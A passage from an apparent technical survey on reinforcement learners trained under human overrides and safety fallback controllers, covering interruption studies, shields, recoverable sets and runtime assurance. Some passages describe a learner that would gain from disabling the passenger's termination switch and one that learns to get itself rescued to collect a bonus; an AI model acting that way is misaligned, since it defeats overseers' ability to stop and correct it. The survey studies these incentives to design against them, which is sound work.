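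"Best policy" here means the best policy for a world where the passenger ends rides. Orseau and Armstrong measured their learners against the best policy for a world without interruptions, so a learner can pass one test and fail the other.

### The backseat driver

For problems too large for a table, Tennenholtz and colleagues built TermPG, a policy-gradient method with three neural networks that estimate the costs. It uses the lowest of the three estimates at each step, gives the accumulated cost to the policy as an extra input, and discounts the future by the estimated chance of survival. It also assumes that passengers forget, so it adds up costs only over a recent window. (Strictly, this loses the Markov property again, because updating the sum requires knowing which old cost is about to drop out of the window. In the experiments, windows of half or double the right length made little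 difference.)

They tested it in a driving game with five lanes and a reward for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road, and the learner could discover this only from terminations. For the other version, five people watched recorded driving and ended it whenever they felt "continual discomfort". A model trained on the resulting 512 terminations then simulated the passenger.

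| Method | Reward, coins | Reward, human terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores terminations | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Has a memory but no cost estimates | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Fixed penalty for each termination | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG, with estimated costs subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

A policy with a memory could in principle work out the accumulated cost, but it did no better than one that ignored terminations. Subtracting the estimated costs from the reward gives the learner a reason to avoid discomfort even when the ride is nearly over. This improved results a lot with the human data and worsened them with the coins. The results are averages of five training runs. Nobody rode in the car while it learned, so the human result depends on how well the model captured five people's reactions to recordings.

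### A takeover with a price

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* changes how a takeover ends. The human drives for a set number of steps and then gives control back, and each takeover has a cost $k$. The agent's policy and the human's are both fixed, so the only decision left is when the human should step in. The takeover's value is calculated as for any takeover collapsed into a single step, and the human should step in whenever that value minus $k$ exceeds the value of letting the agent continue.

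The learner can use the same comparison in reverse to interpret an override. If the operator is acting sensibly, they stepped in because they expected to gain more than $k$. Staying out is weaker evidence of approval, since they may have noticed a mistake that was not worth correcting.

The operator must also be able to predict what the agent will do, which depends on what they have seen it do before. In a study with 160 participants, a simulated car drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. Participants watched five recorded runs, then picked from pairs of paused scenes the one where they would take over. Those whose five runs gave a better picture of the agent's policy chose better ($p = 0.02$). Operators who have seen different runs can therefore differ on whether to override the same driving.

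### Blocking single actions

After a termination, the learner has to work out which behaviour caused it. This is much easier if the operator instead blocks a single action before the machine carries it out. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched every action that a learner proposed. When an action would have been catastrophic, the human substituted a safe one and replaced the reward with a large penalty. The penalty applied to the action the learner had proposed, so the learner had a reason not to propose it again.

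The program also stored every state and action with a label showing whether the human had blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier called the Blocker on these labels, and it took the human's place for the rest of training. They set it to block uncertain cases, because a needless block does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

The experiments used three Atari games, slowed down so that the human could keep up. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

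In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. With oversight, the learner mastered the game without causing any. The same Blocker also worked for other learners, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, the learner was not supposed to shoot its own defensive barriers. It never did, and it still played well. In Road Runner, the aim was to avoid losing a life on the first level. Deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. When catastrophes varied, the Blocker could miss those that looked unlike its training examples.

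Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that received the penalty but whose actions went ahead anyway, and these never completely stopped causing catastrophes. This seems to be because they forget. Once a learner avoids an action, the action disappears from its recent experience, the network's estimate of it drifts, and the learner eventually tries it again. In Pong, a learner under the Blocker's protection still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers froze its learning, and to zero when they also made it always take its most probable action. A table of action values would not drift this way, but a neural network may need the operator, or a stand-in, for as long as it keeps learning.

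Saunders and colleagues also calculated how long a human has to watch, by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. For Pong this was $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A learner that already avoided the forbidden zone fairly well, with one attempt in 100,000 observations, would need 110 days of watching to produce the same 120 examples. In a conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) estimated that 4 hours of labelling for Space Invaders saved 125 hours of watching the whole training run.

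The scheme needs a human who can recognize trouble in time to stop the action that causes it. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a human could always avert at the last moment. Operators of physical robots usually react after the action has happened, so the learner has to work out which earlier steps prompted the override.

### When people actually step in

In the simplest model, the chance of an override depends on the current state and action, and worse actions are more likely to be overridden. But in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, people stepped in when progress had stalled.

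A model that predicts overrides from only the current state and action cannot account for repeated failed attempts. If a gripper keeps nudging a peg against the edge of a hole, each nudge is reasonable on its own, but the operator may wait after the second and take over after the twentieth. The state and action are the same both times, so the model must give the same probability of an override.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared three models on recordings they had not used for fitting. In the table, precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of interventions that a model predicted.

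| Model of when people intervene | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When recent progress is low | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress is the best predictor, but it isn't a good one, since nearly five out of six predicted interventions did not happen. The model is useful for simulating operators in bulk, as Teegavarapu and colleagues intended, but it leaves a lot of doubt about what any single override meant.

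People's own explanations are consistent with this. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices said they waited for clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was making no progress. Some participants gave the robot a certain amount of time to recover before they intervened.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used a much larger set of recordings, with 120 people and 3,585 corrections of a real robot arm placing shapes in coloured holes. They trained a network to predict corrections from seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the right hole and whether its speed and direction were steady. It predicted corrections better than a network given only a measure of the motion's efficiency. They conclude that the decision to step in depends on history.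 That is probably right, but both networks' inputs covered the whole trajectory, so the comparison shows only that people respond to more than efficiency.

In the same study, the timing of a correction helped to identify the intended hole at the start of the correction, when the only other clues were where the person had grabbed the arm and which way they were pushing. Once the person had let go, usually right by the hole, the timing added nothing. It also stopped helping when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, and many people waited that long.

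People's tolerance also depends on the robot's record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, gave 60 people the same task with an arm that, left alone, would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of trials. People more often withheld needed corrections from the less competent robot and more often made unneeded corrections to the more competent one. The researchers had expected the opposite. If this holds for a robot that improves over time, the hidden costs are not fixed, and people may later override behaviour that they accepted early in training.

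Operators may also hold back on purpose. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends helping a robot through its first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the paper recommends leaving it alone until time runs out so that it explores, and demonstrating the task again only after five failures in a row. This may well be good advice for training, but a learner that counts every step without an override as approval would wrongly infer that the operator approved of the robot's mistakes.

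### Late overrides

Suppose a car drifts off its path and the operator grabs the wheel just before it hits a tree. The correction shows the learner how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) uses this example and measures the effect of late corrections on a simulated humanoid, with a program playing the expert. A learner trained to copy the expert's corrections, with the same amount of data in each case, scored 4,165 when the expert reacted quickly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

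Zhu and colleagues model an expert who resembles Tennenholtz and colleagues' passenger. Errors add up over a recent window, and the expert steps in when the sum exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. In Zhu and colleagues' model, however, the threshold rises when the expert is distracted or trusts the robot to recover, so the same override can follow a small error or a large one. They therefore ask the experts to rate afterwards how late they intervened, from 1 for a minor slip to 4 for a crash they could no longer prevent.

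These ratings make it possible to compare different stretches of driving. Suppose stretch $i$ led to an override at threshold $\alpha_i$, while stretch $j$ did not at a threshold $\alpha_j$ that was no higher. Then

$$\text{cost}_i > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge \text{cost}_j,$$

so stretch $i$ must have contained more error. A network learns a cost for each state and action that agrees with as many of these comparisons as possible. The learner then copies the corrections where there are any, and avoids costly actions everywhere else. The comparisons were not enough by themselves. The network also needed practice examples in which the researchers added random noise to an expert's action and used the size of the noise as the cost.

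With human experts on a simulated highway, the learner crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a learner that only copied corrections. The rates were 24% and 36% at a roundabout, and 40% and 45% at an intersection, where both learners completed about the same number of turns. The method depends on operators who can judge how late they intervened. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' ratings with a rough guess at how late they had intervened, the highway rate rose to 58%.

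Zhu and colleagues assume that people react later as a robot improves, because they come to trust it. Wang and colleagues' 2025 study found that people were quicker to correct the better robot. Both could be right, since Zhu and colleagues describe attention fading over a long session, while Wang and colleagues compared groups of people who each watched a robot of constant quality. But a learner that uses the wrong assumption to interpret late overrides will misestimate how serious its errors were.

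### Using what the operator did

Most current robot systems also learn from the operator's actions. HIL-SERL, a widely used training system that *UniIntervene++* describes and builds on, stores every step in a replay buffer, the past experience the learner trains on. It also stores the operator's corrections in a second buffer, alongside demonstrations of the whole task. The learner draws on both buffers, so it trains on a correction more often than on an ordinary step.

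*SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann et al., 2025) uses a similar arrangement to train a robot to plug in industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. While the operator holds down a button, their commands replace the policy's. The robot learned the task within three hours and ended up faster than a skilled person operating it by hand. It learned fastest when operators kept their corrections short and specific and otherwise let the policy explore.

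These systems learn off-policy and receive no penalty for the takeover itself, so the corrections only give the learner experience of what happens after other, often better, actions. This is close to Q-learning with the executed actions logged, which Orseau and Armstrong showed to be safely interruptible, though their proof doesn't extend to neural networks. So in principle, a learner can benefit from the operator's actions without learning to avoid the operator.

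Learning from human overrides takes human effort. Across five tasks with a real arm, HIL-SERL reached an average success rate of 84% with a human intervention rate of 54%. *UniIntervene++* replaces most human corrections with automatic ones, which go into the same two buffers, and reached 90% with a human intervention rate of 0.8%. It also occasionally withholds help to test what the policy can do alone, because success with help is weak evidence of that.

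Some methods train the policy to copy the corrections, which assumes that the corrections are good. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this with a reference policy that could estimate how long the robot would need to finish after any action. The robot would take 3.16 times as long after a correction as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as long after the actions in people's demonstrations. In 30% of corrections, the robot ended up further from its goal. Depending on the person, the operator's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of cases. The operator may also have a different solution in mind. For example, if the operator grasps an object from the left and the policy has been learning to grasp it from the right, copying the operator trains the policy toward two conflicting grasps.

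Their method, Q-OIL, therefore treats corrections mainly as hints about where to explore, with only light copying. It adds a bonus to the reward whenever the operator acts. With ordinary Q-learning this would backfire, because the Bellman equation passes value back to earlier steps. A bonus of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 would add up to 0.45 to the value of the mistake that made the operator step in, and the learner would learn to get itself rescued. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two critics. The task critic trains on the real reward only. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, uses the target

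$$r + \text{bonus} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

so the bonus counts for the operator's own action and goes no further back. As overrides become rarer, the bonus matters less and less.

Q-OIL was tested on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts, while the same method without the bonus never succeeded. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30% without the bonus. With Q-OIL, operators were in control for 18% of training steps in the first task and 11% in the second, compared with 25% and 24% without the bonus.

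RLIF, another recent method, does the reverse by giving a negative reward at the moment of takeover and propagating it back to earlier steps. This is a sensible way to assign blame, because the cause of an override usually lies earlier. But it also teaches the learner to avoid overrides, which raises the old objection again.

### Bias against wasted knowledge

Orseau and Armstrong objected that learning from interruptions changes the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) work out when this happens to a learner that only tries to avoid overrides. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the operator steps in after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy's override rate is the average of $\phi$ over the states it visits and the actions it takes there. If the operator reacts to every departure from the best policy, only the best policy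 has a rate of zero, and avoiding overrides solves the task. But if the operator reacts only to one disastrous action in one state, almost every policy has a rate of zero, including many useless ones.

One example is a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who steps in when it descends too fast near the ground. A learner that only avoids overrides learns to stay away from the ground. In the fast/slow example, such a learner would always run the machine slowly, even when running it fast is worth more, and switching the machine off would meet its objective equally well.

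Pronovost and colleagues call an operator's overrides informative if all the policies with the lowest override rate earn similar amounts of true reward. When the overrides are less informative, the learner needs another source of information about the task. They use an earlier policy $\pi_0$, trained for instance on demonstrations, and have the learner maximize the discounted sum of

$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\big),$$

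where the second term is a penalty for departing from $\pi_0$. They prove that the result is overridden no more often than $\pi_0$, and less often unless $\pi_0$ already had the lowest possible rate. The theorem promises fewer overrides, not a better landing, but in their experiments the lander did land. Tennenholtz and colleagues' learner has a reward for the task as well, so it has no reason to hover.

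Whether to learn from overrides depends mostly on why operators step in. If the reward is complete and the overrides come from something temporary, such as a training schedule or a cautious engineer, the learner should ignore them. If it estimated hidden costs from them, it would mistake accidents for preferences. The harm depends on when the overrides occur. Those that occur regardless of what the learner does mostly affect the estimate of $b$ and need not make any particular action look bad, but overrides that always happen in the same corridor will make that corridor look bad.

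If the reward leaves something out, overrides can supply what is missing. This works if the operator objects to the behaviour itself, does so fairly consistently, and reacts to something the state records. For example, if the warehouse robot's state includes the weather, being carried indoors in the rain penalises being outside in the rain, which is what the owner wants. Otherwise, it penalises being outside in any weather, and the robot stops fetching boxes on dry days too.

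The learner's incentive to prevent overrides also depends on how it uses the estimated costs. Tennenholtz and colleagues' basic learner uses them to predict when it will lose future reward, so it would gain from anything that prevents terminations, including disabling the switch. A learner that subtracts the costs from its reward, and whose runs continue after an override, has less to gain, because a sharp lane change reduces its reward by the same amount whether or not the passenger can react. This holds only while the estimates stay fixed. If the learner disables the switch and keeps training, every later step counts as one the passenger accepted, and the estimated costs fall. To prevent this, the designer has to exclude from the estimate every step at which the operator could not have intervened.

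## What a fallback controller can guarantee

A learner that infers hidden costs from overrides has to make some of the mistakes first. A fallback controller can rule out certain mistakes from the first step, even if the learner is untrained or broken. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the learner, but it does require strong assumptions about the fallback controller, the switching rule and the designer's knowledge of the machine.

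### The recoverable set

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that has to stop before a certain point on the track. At regular intervals a learner chooses between accelerating and braking, while the fallback controller always brakes. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the learner chooses once a second, and each second of braking reduces the speed by 1 m/s while each second of accelerating adds 0.5 m/s.

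Braking to a halt from speed $v$ at rate $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, which here is 200 m. A train with 150 m left has not yet passed the point, but it can no longer stop in time. A switching rule therefore has to check whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe, not just whether the present state is safe.

The recoverable set is the set of states from which it could. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define such a set by two conditions. Let $N(s,a)$ contain every state that might follow action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi_E(s)$ be the fallback controller's action. A set $X$ is recoverable if it contains no unsafe states and

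$$N\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big) \subseteq X \quad \text{for every } s \in X.$$

(Miller and colleagues treat the case where only one state can follow each action.) The safety argument then has three premises:

1. The system starts in $X$.
2. From every state in $X$, the fallback controller keeps the system in $X$.
3. The switching rule carries out the learner's action $a$ only if $N(s,a) \subseteq X$. Otherwise the fallback controller acts.

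Every step from a state in $X$ therefore leads to another state in $X$, whichever controller acts, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the train, $X$ contains the states with at least $v^2/2b$ of track left. The learner may accelerate only if the train could still brake in time after a second of acceleration, which requires about 230 m of track. A rule that checked only whether the train would still be short of the point a second later would let it accelerate with 21 m left, and it would overshoot by more than 200 m. No fixed lookahead works for every system, because for any lookahead length there can be a system whose point of no return comes one step earlier than the lookahead covers.

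### What the premises demand

The second premise depends on a model of the dynamics, at least of how the machine behaves under the fallback controller. If the train's brakes actually slow it by only 0.7 m/s per second, stopping takes 286 m. A train that starts braking with 200 m left overshoots by 86 m, even though the switching rule worked as designed.

The third premise requires timely detection. If the learner chooses every two seconds instead of every second, the train needs 262 m before it may accelerate. If the designer assumed one second but the computer takes two, the train can overshoot by 31 m. Sensors usually only narrow the present state down to a range of possibilities, so the check has to pass for all of them.

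Both premises need a bound on disturbances, since $N(s,a)$ has to include everything that might happen. A generous bound restricts what the agent can do. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step on a small grid. Three steps later it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grid, so a robot that has to avoid them all has few places left to go.

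The largest possible recoverable set is often hard to compute. Miller and colleagues worked out a recoverable set for only the simplest of their five test problems. The designer can use a smaller set and keep the same guarantee, but the learner then loses control sooner.

### The Simplex architecture

One common version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. Its decision module applies the switching rule to choose between a high-performance controller, which may be a learner and needs no guarantees, and a simpler fallback controller with known properties. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built one for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path because the pavement is only 2 m wide.

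The designer starts from the region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback controller brings the robot back to its path. This isn't yet a recoverable set, because the robot may swing more than 1 m away from the path before returning to it. They have to remove the states that break the 1 m limit, and then make sure that the fallback controller never takes the robot from a remaining state to a removed one.

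The decision module also needs a rule for handback. If it returned control as soon as the learner's next action looked safe, the two controllers could alternate at the edge of the set, with the learner pushing outwards and the fallback controller pulling back. If every check is correct, this can't take the robot out of the set, but it can leave it swinging from side to side. Jäger and colleagues therefore require a dwell time $T_d$, a minimum period under the fallback controller that lets the robot settle. If the last takeover happened at time $t_E$, the learner acts only when

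$$x' \in X \quad \text{and} \quad t \ge t_E + T_d,$$

where $x'$ is the predicted next state under the learner's action. A looser version allows some shorter periods as long as the average is long enough.

A dwell time makes the probability of a handback depend on how long ago the takeover began, so a model of who is in control must include that elapsed time in its state to remain Markov.

### Switching as a decision with two actions

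A switching rule that guarantees safety can give control to the fallback controller much more often than necessary. Miller and colleagues show this with a system that has two safe states. The untrusted controller alternates between them forever. The fallback controller stays in the first state but crashes from the second, so the recoverable set contains only the first. The switching rule therefore never lets the untrusted controller act, although letting it act all the time would be safe.

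They therefore treat runtime assurance, the engineering term for this kind of supervised switching, as a separate decision process. The state is that of the machine, and the two actions are "use the safe controller" and "use the untrusted one". The reward can be 1 for every step under the untrusted controller. The task is to find the switching rule that earns the most reward while never reaching an unsafe state.

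An ordinary reinforcement learner can solve this if unsafe states carry a large enough penalty. With $n$ states and a maximum reward of $r_{\max}$ per step, Miller and colleagues prove that

$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

is enough. The untrusted controller can never earn more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. In a deterministic system, a fixed rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so within $n$ steps, and even after that much discounting the penalty is larger than anything the rule could have earned. If the best achievable total is zero or more, the best rule is therefore safe. If it is negative, no safe rule exists.

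The penalty grows quickly with the number of states, $n$. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, it is about 29 with 10 states and about 376,000 with 100. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced $n$ with the maximum number of steps in a run and used a discount factor of 0.995, which lowers the penalty to about 1,500 for a run of 400 steps.

They trained neural networks to switch controllers in five simulated vehicle problems, and compared them with a hand-made rule that computes which states the vehicle could reach under the untrusted controller. The table gives the share of time the vehicle spent under the untrusted controller, averaged over 100 trials with random starting conditions.

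| Problem | Learned rule | Hand-made rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 65% | 20% |
| Following a leader along curves | 57% | 7% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Flight in three dimensions, with obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four followers at once | 47% | 54% |

Neither rule caused a safety violation in these trials. The learned rule was also faster, taking about 6 milliseconds per decision with four followers, compared with 876 for the hand-made rule. Results were mixed against a second hand-made rule, which only simulates ahead. In separate runs, the learned rule used the untrusted controller more in three-dimensional flight (about 88% compared with 66%) and less when following a leader along curves (50% compared with 67%). The second hand-made rule caused a violation in two of three cruise-control runs.

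The safety argument requires a recoverable set, but the hand-made rules used one only for cruise control. Elsewhere they checked directly for unsafe states. In one separate cruise-control run, even the reachability rule caused a violation, so one of the argument's premises must have failed. For instance, the run may have started outside the set.

The learned rule has no guarantee of its own in these tests, because the theorem covers the exact best rule and a trained network only approximates it. Miller and colleagues kept only networks that had behaved safely in evaluation, and 100 trials without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

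The two-action process also gives up the most attractive feature of the original argument, that safety does not depend on the untrusted controller. The process treats that controller as a fixed part of the environment, so the switching rule is safe only with that controller. If someone retrains the controller, the switching rule may need retraining too.

### Certain within the model

The remaining methods differ in the strength of their guarantees. The strongest guarantees are certain to hold if the model is right. Jin and colleagues give such a guarantee for a shield, a program that checks each action and replaces any it can't verify.

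A simple shield substitutes the fallback controller's action only when the learner is about to do something unsafe. Jin and colleagues' predictive shield checks whether the learner's current policy would stay safe for the next $N$ steps. If it wouldn't, the shield copies the learner's action values for nearby states and runs a short simulated training session on the copy, replacing unsafe actions as it would in reality. The learner then picks its action from the updated copy, and the shield checks that action once more.

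They prove that the system never violates its safety constraints if it starts in a state from which the fallback controller is safe. The proof takes one line, since the final check lets only verified actions through. Errors in the simulated training can lead to a poor route but not to a collision. In their experiments, the learner's training grid lacks some obstacles present in the test grid, but the guarantee still holds because the shield's own safety model includes them. The guarantee would fail if an obstacle were missing from that model too.

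*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) starts with only a set of safe states, without a model of the dynamics or a finished fallback controller. At every step the system receives two actions, a regular one that keeps costs down and an emergency one that keeps the state in the safe set. The emergency controller plans for the worst regular action, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller behaving well.

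It maximises $\Lambda$, the factor by which the probability of still being in the safe set is multiplied at each step in the long run. If $\Lambda$ is 0.999, that probability falls to roughly 37% after 1,000 steps. If it is 1, the system can stay safe indefinitely. The emergency controller learns quickly and the regular controller slowly, so that the emergency controller is almost fixed while the regular one learns.

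Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's action values converge with probability 1. If some emergency policy can keep the system safe whatever the regular controller does, the policy derived from the limiting values is also certain to keep it safe. But this guarantee applies to the exact limit, with exploration switched off. The convergence proof requires the learner to try every pair of actions in every safe state infinitely often, including the dangerous pairs, so unlike a pre-designed fallback controller, this one doesn't protect the system during training.

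In two simulated tasks, a grid and a simplified car, the learned policies had a violation probability of exactly zero over 60 decisions, while two competing methods had high violation probabilities. However, the emergency controller's problem was fairly easy. It chose between a "normal" mode and a "shield" mode that blocked every dangerous move by construction, so it only had to discover that the shield worked. The car task also did not meet one of the theorem's assumptions, as Lin and colleagues point out.

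### Safe with a stated probability

Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield deals with a model that is incomplete at the start. In one version of the train example, the train doesn't respond exactly to the controls. If the learner commands an acceleration $u$, the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, with both numbers unknown. The shield may count only on the braking rate it can be sure of,

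$$\theta_{\text{low}}\, b - \varphi_{\text{high}},$$

where the subscripts mark the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. Suppose that $\theta$ is at first known only to be at least 0.8 and $\varphi$ at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.7, and stopping from 20 m/s takes 286 m. If measurements raise the first bound to 0.95 and lower the second to 0.02, the distance falls to 215 m, and the learner can run the train faster for longer.

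An expert must use proof software to prove that the argument works for every value of the bounds. The proof must show that the controller and the physics keep the system in the recoverable set, that the set contains no unsafe states, that at least one permitted action always exists, and that each way of updating the bounds is statistically sound. While the train is running, the computer just inserts the latest bounds, without repeating the proof.

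The measurements are noisy, so each new bound may be wrong. For an upper bound with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the shield has to add 4.75 standard deviations to a single measurement with normally distributed noise. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces this margin to about half a standard deviation. The shield subtracts each update's failure probability from a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designer will accept. Once the budget runs out, the shield skips further updates and keeps its current bounds.

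Dividing the failure budget among many updates requires only a modestly larger margin. For example, if the designer divides a budget of one in a million equally among 1,000 updates, the margin for a single measurement rises from 4.75 to 6 standard deviations. A fixed failure rate per step would be much worse, since a rate of one in a million per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over a million steps.

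The program that decides which measurements to combine must do so without using their values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes ten times and keep only the most favorable result. Similarly, the shield can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because it may have influenced where the train went next.

### A guarantee of reaching the goal

A learner can inherit useful properties other than safety from a fallback controller. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) start with a controller that reliably reaches a goal and stays there, though inefficiently, and aim to let a trained learner improve on it without losing that reliability.

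Their wrapper uses the learner's own critic, the network that estimates future reward. It records the highest value so far and lets the learner act whenever the current value exceeds that record by at least a margin $\nu$. When the value falls short, the wrapper still lets the learner act with probability $\rho_t$, which shrinks over time fast enough that the sum of all the $\rho_t$ is finite. The fallback controller acts at all other times, and always once the system is in the goal region.

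The main theorem requires the critic's values to have an upper limit, so the record can rise by $\nu$ only a finite number of times. The random permissions also eventually stop, because the sum of $\rho_t$ is finite. From then on, the fallback controller has permanent control and reaches the goal from wherever the learner left the system. Malaniya and colleagues allow it a failure probability $\varepsilon$, but this makes no real difference because they require a success probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every state. A run that has gone badly so far still has that chance, so it can't keep failing for ever.

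"Eventually" can be a long time. In the simulated underwater vehicle task, $\nu$ is 0.04 and the critic's upper limit is 0. If the critic started at −500, the record could rise by $\nu$ 12,500 times, but a run lasts only 1,500 steps. In that case, the theorem places no practical limit on the learner within the run, and the result depends on the learner and the settings.

| Controller, underwater vehicle | Well-trained learner | Poorly trained learner |
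|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller alone | −660, goal reached in 100% | −660, goal reached in 100% |
| Learner alone | −539, 100% | −5,824, 5% |
| Wrapper, no random permissions | −560, 100% | −1,148, 100% |
| Wrapper, few random permissions | −498, 100% | −1,889, 100% |
| Wrapper, many random permissions | −537, 100% | −5,647, 10% |

Each entry gives the average return and the share of 100 runs that ended at the goal. With a good learner and few random permissions, the wrapper did better than either the learner or the fallback controller alone. With a poor learner, it did worse than the fallback controller alone at every setting. The results for a simulated robot with a well-trained learner show the weakness of a guarantee that concerns only the distant future. At the second most permissive setting, the robot reached its goal in only 6% of runs. Runs lasted 1,000 steps, and by the end the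 random permissions still let the learner act nearly half the time.

The wrapper doesn't prevent safety violations on the way. The theorem would still hold if a vehicle hit a rock, as long as the fallback controller could free it afterwards.

### Unfamiliar readings as a trigger

All the guarantees so far need a model, a long training period or a fallback controller with proven properties. Designers who have none of these can still switch to a fallback controller whenever the learner is in a situation that looks unfamiliar, on the grounds that its training no longer applies.

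*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) applies this to a simulated particle accelerator, where a learner sets the strengths of 22 magnets. The fallback controller is a slower search method that makes small adjustments and moves the settings in whichever direction improves the beam. It needs no model, but in a problem this large it can get stuck at mediocre settings.

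A neural network trained on 680,000 simulated beam profiles compresses each new profile into three numbers. The switching rule measures how far these numbers lie from the centre of the training data, allowing for the spread in each direction, and hands over control when the distance exceeds a threshold. Saxena and Scheinker tested this on a magnet that gradually moved by up to a metre, which never happened in the learner's training. The distance was mostly between 2 and 4 for ordinary profiles, and about 5 to 6 for profiles with the magnet far out of place.

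The evidence therefore shows that the detector can separate these two groups. It does not show that the accelerator is still recoverable when the alarm goes off. Unfamiliar profiles can be harmless, and a beam can hit the wall just after a familiar-looking one. The scores of the two groups are also close, so a cautious threshold causes needless handovers and a relaxed one causes late ones. Since the rule has no dwell time, a score that hovers around the threshold would switch control back and forth.

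### When neither controller is safe

Miller and colleagues' simplest example has a state from which both controllers lead straight to a crash. The train with 150 m left is in another such state. The safety argument doesn't apply once the system is in one of these states, because it relies on keeping the system out of them.

A system can still end up outside the recoverable set if one of the premises fails. An engineer may switch on the protection in the middle of a run, or a disturbance may exceed its bound. The set can also shrink so that it no longer contains the system. If the train has 230 m left, which is enough to stop, and a signaller moves the stopping point 60 m closer, the remaining 170 m is too short.

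The designer then needs a different criterion, such as the amount of damage. With 150 m left, full braking still cuts the train's speed at the stopping point from 20 m/s to 10 m/s. Miller and colleagues' penalty doesn't reflect this reduction because it is the same for every unsafe state. When a crash is unavoidable, discounting therefore favours a later crash over an earlier one, however hard the impact.

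### Safe but never finished

A train that always brakes never passes the stopping point, but it may never reach the station. Jin and colleagues tested a shield whose fallback action was to stop. When new obstacles blocked the robot's usual route across the grid, it stopped in front of them indefinitely. With their predictive shield looking one step ahead, the robot found a way round that was on average 6% longer than the shortest possible route. With the shield looking zero steps ahead, the robot went round in a loop.

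In the second test, a closed gate opened at the third step, so stopping was the best response. The robot with the simple shield waited and then took the shortest route, while the robot with the predictive shield took a route 6% longer. If the gate had stayed shut, the robot with the simple shield would have waited forever. The two shields were equally safe throughout, so the safety theorem doesn't help a designer choose between them.

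In principle, one switching rule can combine the recoverable set with the wrapper's idea. The rule lets the learner act only if every possible next state is recoverable and the learner has not used up a fixed allowance of steps. The system then stays safe, and once the allowance runs out, the fallback controller takes it to the goal. This works only if the fallback controller can reach the goal from every recoverable state without leaving the set, so a controller that can only stop the system is not enough.

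A best such rule may not exist. Miller and colleagues describe a system in which the untrusted controller collects rewards and the safe controller visits a goal. The switching rule must ensure at least one visit to the goal, but each visit means losing some reward. Because later rewards count for less, a later visit loses less, so any rule that ensures a visit can be improved by delaying it.

Setting a deadline for the visit solves this. If the state includes the time left and whether the visit has happened, running out of time without a visit counts as an unsafe state, and the penalty method applies again. The recoverable set then contains only the states from which the fallback controller can still make the visit in time.

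## Training a learner under a fallback controller

The safety argument for a fallback controller holds however badly the learner behaves. This is a drawback during training, because the learner can behave badly without causing an accident it could learn from. For example, if a learner driving a train accelerates too close to the stopping point and the fallback controller brakes in time, the train still stops where it should, and the log contains no accident.

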